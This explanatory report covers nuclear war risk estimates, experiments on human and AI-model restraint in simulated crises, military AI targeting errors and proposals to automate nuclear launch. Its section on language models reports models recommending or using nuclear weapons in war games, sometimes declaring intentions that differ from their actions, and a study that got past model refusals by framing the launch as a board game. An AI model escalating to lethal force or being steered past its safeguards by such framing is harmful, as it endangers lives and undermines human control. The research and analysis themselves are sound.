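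The lower limit is the weak point because it depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. Hellman puts the risk that it would have become a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, the chance of surviving fifteen such crises is 21 percent. At Bundy's estimate of 1 percent, it is 86 percent, and an annual risk of 0.1 percent no longer looks too low. One such crisis every 66 years, with a 10 percent risk, adds only 0.15 percent a year. For the total to reach 1 percent a year, either the risk in the Cuban crisis must have been far above 10 percent, or most of the annual risk must come from other routes to nuclear war.

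In 2022 Hellman compared the risk of nuclear war in each year of fighting in Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette, or about 17 percent. At that rate, the chance of getting through the first three years without nuclear war would have been 58 percent, so its absence is little evidence against his estimate.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events are enough to cause a failure. Theirs traces a false alarm through the American sequence of conferences up to the president and a decision to launch. They used American false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain steps. They also considered a nuclear terrorist attack that one country might mistake for an attack by the other. They assumed that in calm periods leaders would want both satellites and radars to report an attack, but that in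 a crisis one type of sensor might be enough.

A rough version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, or about 2.7 a year. If one in ten led to an attack conference and leaders fired after one in ten of those, the risk would be 2.7 percent a year. If both rates were one in 100, it would be 0.027 percent. The record cannot show which is right. None of the four led to an attack conference, but even if half of all such conferences did, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in four.

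Barrett and colleagues ran their model in two ways. In "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", they would believe one only during a crisis, so the yearly risk depends on how often crises happen. The model also treats Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the chance of a Soviet launch on a false alarm was close to zero, and the model overstates that risk for the Cold War.

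A model like this may be more useful for comparing policies than for its overall risk estimate. IEET, a technology think tank, reports in a summary of the paper that the modelled risk fell when each country's submarines were moved further from the other's coast and when the alert level was lowered for part of the time. It adds that analysts would first have to check how these changes affect other dangers, including deliberate attack.

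Baum and colleagues set out fourteen scenarios for how a nuclear war could start but declined to give a probability, because experts disagree about how close past incidents came. Katzenstein doubts that anyone can calculate such odds. He recounts that Stanley Kubrick, who was planning a film about the start of a nuclear war, visited the strategist Thomas Schelling soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling told him that he could not think of a plausible way for such a war to begin. An estimate built from scenarios omits the routes that nobody has imagined, so it is too low by an unknown amount unless it overestimates the routes it includes.

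## Experiments on who hesitates, people and AI models

Hellman had to guess how often a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and Barrett and colleagues how often leaders would believe a false alarm. Experiments can replace some of that guesswork by putting many people, or many runs of an AI model, into the same invented crisis and counting their choices. The counts vary too much between scenarios to give a single figure for human or machine restraint.

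### Public support for a nuclear strike

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. Many people evidently disliked nuclear weapons but would accept using them for a better chance of success.

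Sagan and Valentino later asked about killing civilians. In their 2017 scenario, the United States could continue a ground war in Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Scientific American reports that about 56 percent of respondents chose the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and that support fell only to about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, about 59 percent would have backed a president who ordered the strike.

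In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reused the scenario with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. They varied the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000 and left them out of one version. Respondents knew that the United States would win the war either way. Support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save, but it was already significant at 100, even for the bomb that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, or 20,000 for each American soldier saved.

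The respondents first chose between the ground war and one bomb, then saw both bombs alongside the ground war. The comparison made the smaller bomb more attractive, because killing 100,000 people looked like a lesser evil next to killing 2 million. A real president also picks from a prepared list of options, so a planner who adds a more destructive option could make the others look moderate without arguing for any of them.

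Support for a nuclear strike also varied with respondents' attitudes toward punishment. Slovic and colleagues asked eight questions about these attitudes, such as whether murderers should face the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Each punitive answer predicted more support for a strike. If the same is true of leaders, a president's temperament could matter as much as the facts of the crisis.

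The surveys may understate how willing people would be to use nuclear weapons. *Wargames as Data* (2023) cites evidence that people's survey answers reflect their ideals more than their behaviour. But it adds that surveys can't easily include an opponent who responds, and the prospect of retaliation might make people more cautious.

### Officials in war games and players in a president's chair

The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. So Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials played through possible nuclear wars. The players decided against launching. They feared nuclear retaliation, but also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Their restraint fits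 the historical record, in which the answer to Pauly's title question has been an almost unqualified no, according to Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019).

These officials appear to have hesitated more than the public, but they faced a different choice. They sat around a table with colleagues and had to consider nuclear retaliation, while the survey respondents answered alone and chose between two options in a hypothetical war against a country without nuclear weapons. Military effectiveness influenced both groups. The officials may have had similar preferences to the public but better reasons to hold back. A fair test would give both groups the same scenario.

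Players showed far less restraint in a simulation of a missile alarm. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality game in which the player, as president, has about fifteen minutes to respond to a reported attack. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), named after the president's code card, contains transcripts of the play and follow-up interviews. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that the players were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

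*15 minutes to save the world* (2021), a Guardian article reposted by ISPR, describes a simulation in which a voice tells the player that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the aide carrying the codes says nothing. Most players picked one of three escalatory options, and very few chose not to respond. Riles, who interviewed Weiner for the newsletter Everyday Ambassador, reports that two-thirds launched even when warned that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false.

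Weiner said that players wished they knew more, "but there was pressure to make a decision anyway." The reported results do not compare fifteen minutes with a longer deadline, or a president alone with one who has advisers, so they cannot show whether the deadline, the isolation or the reported attack made people launch. But many players had doubts and launched anyway, which suggests that doubt alone may not stop a president who feels obliged to act.

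### Advice from a machine

In a real alarm, people would get much of their information from machines, so their restraint would depend partly on how far they trusted those machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this trust with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, how much testing and training the adviser had received, and whether the advice was right.

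People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it includes people who rightly accepted good advice. Few people were at the expert end, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both test questions about AI correctly. Pressure had a modest effect. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

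In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only easier rounds in which an AI adviser contradicted the person's first answer.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
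| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Military training may explain why fewer cadets than members of the public followed bad advice. Cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, which made them harder to mislead, while the public did little better than guessing. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had spread further. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public responded to both almost equally.

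Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, though some people may have been sure of their own answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that its combat system correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry suggests that the captain's air warfare adviser overlooked the ship's data rather than rejecting it.

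Reluctance to change one's mind would protect an officer from a false alarm but could be disastrous in a real attack. The experiments also did not test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and its operator has stopped looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people follow wrong advice more often when the machine is consistently accurate. This supports the concern that crews with better warning systems would doubt them less.

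### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also asked AI language models to advise or lead countries in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But it used them in most of its games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and in nearly every run of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026).

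| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state in one of 76 crises, with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Also under 2%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against a rival model for up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 64% of games | Gemini 3 Flash 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 86% |
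| Touchent | Advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round against an opponent with no nuclear weapons | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs | From 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in some conditions to 100% for several models |

Differences between the scenarios probably explain much of this spread. Touchent designed a scenario in which launching guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. This framing may have made a launch seem harmless. Jensen and colleagues offered milder options in more varied crises. In Payne's games, a rival could exploit restraint over many turns.

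Even in the benchmark, the models threatened nuclear use much more often than they recommended it. The share of answers that were either a threat or a strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

#### Deadlines

Payne ran 21 games among the three models in the table. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from about thirty actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, which did not have to match what they did. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

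GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and lost all of those games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Its two full-scale nuclear wars happened when simulated accidents escalated an already extreme choice. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war deliberately. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so the change may not be due to the deadline alone. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have expected far more restraint than it showed with them.

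The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none chose any of them in 329 turns, though losing models sometimes used less violence. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each made a concession to end the Cuban missile crisis.

#### Wording, language and repeated questions

In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when its side was already winning, but in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to analyse in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent of runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs and 13 percent of Japanese ones, while five other models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear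 bombing. This is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the models' training data.

Jensen and colleagues made a smaller change to the wording, adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Which country the models advised had a bigger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

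The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues gave each model each prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, someone who asks five times has about a two-thirds chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An aide who wanted support for a strike could therefore keep asking until the model recommended one. A careful aide could ask several times and treat disagreement as a sign that the advice is unreliable.

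The benchmark did not let models ask for more information, so it cannot show whether a model would delay, which is often the simplest way for a person to stop an escalation.

#### Are models less restrained than people?

Few studies directly compare people with AI models. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. Another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, had no human players. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now far out of date. The 2026 results also apply only to the versions tested, which developers replace within months.

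Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. Comparing the models' 2 percent with the roughly half of Americans who chose to bomb Iran would be misleading, because those Americans had only two options. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly that games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how people would behave.

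Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training data. Published nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts are rarely published. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Either could be true, but neither explains why the same model almost never launched in one study and almost always did in another. The task the model received seems to matter at least as much as any general tendency to escalate.

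### When a threat leaves no room for hesitation

Human hesitation can weaken a nuclear threat, because an opponent may doubt that anyone would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation would make such a threat more believable. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in the future and warns NATO countries, including Britain, against giving Estonia certain kinds of military help. They randomly varied whether the warning was ambiguous, explicitly threatened a nuclear attack that people would launch, or threatened one that a computer would launch without further human intervention.

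Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. Automation added a less certain advantage. All three samples gave some evidence that automated threats were more believable or more effective than threats that people would carry out, but the researchers call it "somewhat inconsistent". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state the result more firmly in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

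Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the MPs showed no significant difference. Politicians may be less worried about such accidents than the people they represent, but the sample of MPs was probably too small to detect a modest effect, since the House of Commons has only 650 members. Fear of an accident could even be useful to a government trying to frighten an opponent.

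The threats could also provoke resistance. Members of the public who read about the automated system supported military spending more and nuclear disarmament less than those who read the ambiguous warning. They also had to accept that the system existed, whereas a real opponent could suspect a bluff.

### Real danger and responsibility

None of the people in these experiments could die, kill anyone or lose a career over their choice. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, writes that simulations "cannot possibly replicate" the pressure of a real crisis, and quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the pressure in 1962 brought out unsuspected strengths in some people and overwhelmed others. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate hesitation. A player in a headset may launch because nobody will be hurt, or hold back because no missiles are really coming.

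A language model faces no danger in a test or in a real crisis. If the armed forces used similar prompts, a test could resemble the model's real use more closely than any game resembles a president's experience. But Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with different instructions, documents and tools may behave differently, so each such system would need its own tests.

The mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s came closer to a realistic test of people, because the officers did not know beforehand that it was an error. Almost all the command centres ignored it, while most of the *Nuclear Biscuit* players launched. Real danger may have made the officers more careful, but they were also trained, the order concerned only readiness, and nobody had told them that missiles were fifteen minutes away.

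## What happens to human doubt when machines supply the judgement

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery had about a minute to decide whether to believe their computer, with their lives apparently at risk. The Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and recommends which to shoot. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen, and the operators did not prevent either shootdown.

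### The Patriot errors of 2003

Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

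The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had them practise on generic threats rather than false alarms. The computer's criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it, and a short delay might have been enough. But the crew thought a missile was aimed at their radar, so waiting looked like the most dangerous choice. They also couldn't easily check with anyone else and lacked the wider picture of the airspace, because the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

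The next day, an American F-16's warning system alerted the pilot that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which was part of a Patriot system, and hit it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. She did not order it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The standby rule was meant to give people time to think, but the order to ready the launchers removed that time.

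The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, almost certainly successfully. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, giving the units millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such chances and the system went wrong once in a million, two shootdowns would be expected. The board called the operating procedures largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control.

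John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army for decades, doubted that human control alone would help. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that people are poor at watching an automated system for long quiet periods and then taking over within seconds. Crews drilled in routines also lack the expertise to tell when the computer is wrong, so they have no grounds for refusing a shot even when they have the authority to.

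### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

A more recent error began with an analyst's question to a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military, falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship and got as far as putting aircraft in the air.

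The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

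People stopped the operation, but very late. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already flying. According to CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), unnamed "officials" dug deeper into the report "only just before the planned operation". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead says the analyst found the error, which looks like a misreading of CNN. The accounts do not give the officials' rank, how much time was left, or why they looked again. The reason matters most because it would show whether a rule required someone to check the sources before any boarding or one person happened to feel uneasy. If it was only one person's unease, the same report could get through next time.

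The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which distributed the report, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate and wanted to know whether there had been other undisclosed failures.

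One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is possible but hard to judge. In 1993 American intelligence, without using a chatbot, wrongly concluded that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found nothing. The incident caused lasting anger in China but did not lead to war. In 2026, however, the Americans were preparing to board a Chinese ship during a war in the region, and inspecting the cargo would have exposed the error only after armed troops were aboard.

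### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of a human reviewer adding little to a machine's judgement comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women militants.

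According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 percent accurate. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have had no real connection with the armed groups. A check of the target's sex could catch only mistakes that involved women, so most mistakes that involved men would have passed. Reviewing the whole list would have taken one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

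The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This description of the written rules does not contradict the officers' accounts of how they applied them. The six officers were anonymous, and no published records show how long reviews usually took, but their accounts of their own work were broadly consistent. The 10 percent figure is less reliable because it measures agreement with the army's own judgement of who was a militant, which could also be wrong.

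### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. American databases still listed the site as part of the base.

The evidence that it was a school was easy to find. The wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times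 investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Before the Minab school strike, software alerts gave people reason to doubt their intelligence, but they overrode them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

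#### How far AI was involved

The military used AI heavily in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the military relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model, Claude, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

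AI's role in the school strike is less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts and thought the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over many years. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg's sources in an unreleased Pentagon review also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in a partisan newsletter, repeated the report under a headline that named only AI as a cause, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

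These accounts are compatible if people left the wrong label in the database, Maven turned the entry into a recommendation, and commanders approved it without updating the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but we can't tell from his statement how much that person examined.

#### What changed afterwards

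Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry could keep misleading anyone who uses them without Maven.

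The government has been slower to explain the error. In July Associated Press (2026) found that it had not directly accepted blame or released its findings, which were still unpublished in October. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered the standard in-depth intelligence review, and that Central Command had locked away interviews that could have helped officers who were still approving strikes. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Whatever the reason, the delay kept the people best placed to doubt later targets from learning what had gone wrong.

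### How review becomes nominal

A review is nominal when a person formally approves each decision but would almost never change one. Review became nominal, or nearly so, in all four systems, but in different ways.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | What might have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A symbol for an incoming missile | A short wait, or a wider radar picture |
| Chinese ship | A standard intelligence report | The original manifest and intercepts |
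| Lavender | A name above a score threshold | The evidence behind the score |
| Minab | A naval base on a target list | Recent imagery or an internet search |

In each case the display left out how uncertain the judgement was. A Patriot operator saw a missile symbol but not how broad the criteria behind it were. The report on the Chinese ship was in a format that officers associate with trained analysts and checked sources. They might have questioned a badly written report, so the second use of AI, to format it, may have done as much harm as the first. The chatbot had also merged public and secret information into one conclusion, which a reader could easily mistake for agreement between two sources when a single program had interpreted both.

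A higher volume of targets makes the problem worse even when the machine is fairly accurate. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a day, 10 percent of them wrong, and careful reviewers catch four of the five errors, so one wrong target is approved. A more accurate system proposes 1,000 targets a day with only 2 percent wrong, but hurried reviewers catch just two of the 20 errors, so 18 are approved. The number of mistaken strikes approved rises eighteenfold, though their share of all approved strikes hardly changes. Something like this could have happened before the Iran war, when planners added hundreds of locations to the target lists within weeks, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

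People who stop doing a task also become worse at checking it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers leave operators the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that would have kept them in practice. An analyst who has compared hundreds of satellite images may notice a new wall around a building that someone who has mostly approved a program's conclusions would probably miss. Cutting specialist staff has a similar effect. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Crow, Warren and colleagues described departures from the Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm, whose staff were supposed to ask about such details.

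It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. The analyst can rely on the software, the commander on the analyst, and the software company on the commander's final approval. An official told Cohen that the failures behind Minab went back years and involved several layers. That may be accurate, but it also makes it hard to say who should have stopped the strike. One of the officers Abraham interviewed described relief as well as distance. He and his colleagues had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 2023, and he said of Lavender: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

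Paul Slovic, who helped run the survey about bombing Iran, and the security scholar Herbert Lin described two related weaknesses in a 2020 essay, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*. People feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. When two values conflict, they tend to choose the one that is easier to defend, which for a leader is usually national security rather than foreign lives. A machine's warning could strengthen this tendency, because an officer can defend a mistake more easily if he followed the warning than if he ignored it on his own judgement.

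Finally, institutions reward speed. Hegseth introduced the Pentagon's AI strategy in January with a promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind China. Some barriers are useless, but re-verifying an old target can also look like bureaucracy, even though it may reveal that the target is a school. The senators complained that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles, and Schuler notes that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output.

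### Panic, misreading and the case for machines

People made serious mistakes in these cases without AI, and defenders of automation can argue that machines would have made fewer. The *Vincennes* is their strongest example, since the ship's computers recorded an airliner climbing while frightened sailors reported it descending. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have spotted the school at Minab, because a program can compare old and new images of every target and search the internet for each address. Reuters reported that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. In the *Yinhe* affair, analysts were wrong about a ship's cargo long before chatbots existed.

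Some automated systems also hold back better than people could. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground, and it does this faster than a frightened crew could. The US Air Force says software that pulls F-16s out of dives has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. But both systems solve physical problems with clear answers that engineers can test many times. Judging whether a building is a school or a ship is carrying weapons parts depends on records that may be old, incomplete or false.

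Automation can therefore remove panic without removing errors that a calm person would have caught. Fear played no part in the Patriot computer's classification of the Tornado, which was still wrong. Machines may be most useful as a second opinion that can only slow an attack. The revised Maven partly serves this purpose, but so did the alerts that commanders bypassed before Minab. A lock would be harder to ignore than an alert. If the software blocked any target with outdated intelligence until a named officer had re-verified it, someone would at least have to sign for a rushed decision. That would also delay some legitimate strikes, which is presumably why commanders would resist it.

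Armed forces could also measure whether their reviewers still act as a brake. Airport security services project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. During an exercise, a military could plant a school among its proposed targets, or a false cargo among its intelligence reports, and count how many reviewers object. The reported test of Lavender covered only the machine's accuracy. The army would also have had to test the officers to learn how often their 20-second reviews caught the machine's mistakes.

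## What automating the launch decision would gain and cost

In the Patriot, Gaza and Minab cases, people still had formal authority to stop an attack. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) suggests that the United States may need a system that chooses and orders nuclear retaliation by itself. Lowther and McGiffin worry less about a mistaken launch than about an attack too fast for anyone to answer.

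### The case for removing people

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the research institute RAND who says a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could also slip past radar and destroy command posts. The president might be dead or unable to reach the forces before anyone had confirmed the attack.

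Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer particular kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and send the order.

An enemy might also gamble that a president would doubt the warning or lose his nerve. A machine would remove that temptation if the enemy believed it would fire. War on the Rocks illustrates this with Schelling's "little black box", a device whose response depends only on what the enemy does. The more automatic it is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". The survey of British politicians and voters gave this idea some support, though not consistently.

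An automated system might even make gentler decisions than a person would. Hill and Gerras (2026), writing for the US Army War College, ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader with AI advice. That leader would be frightened and have only a few minutes to decide, and most *Nuclear Biscuit* players launched on an uncertain warning.

### Replies to the proposal

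Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted eerie similarities between a proposal to automate the launch decision and a Soviet system. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, favoured wide military use of AI but said the following month that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

Automation speeds up the decision but does not help detect the attack. If a cruise missile evades every sensor, a computer cannot respond to it either. The six-minute figure also applies only at short range. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the American coast. Hypersonic gliders are launched on intercontinental missiles, and satellites can detect those launches.

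Lowther and McGiffin discuss three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces and command systems that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
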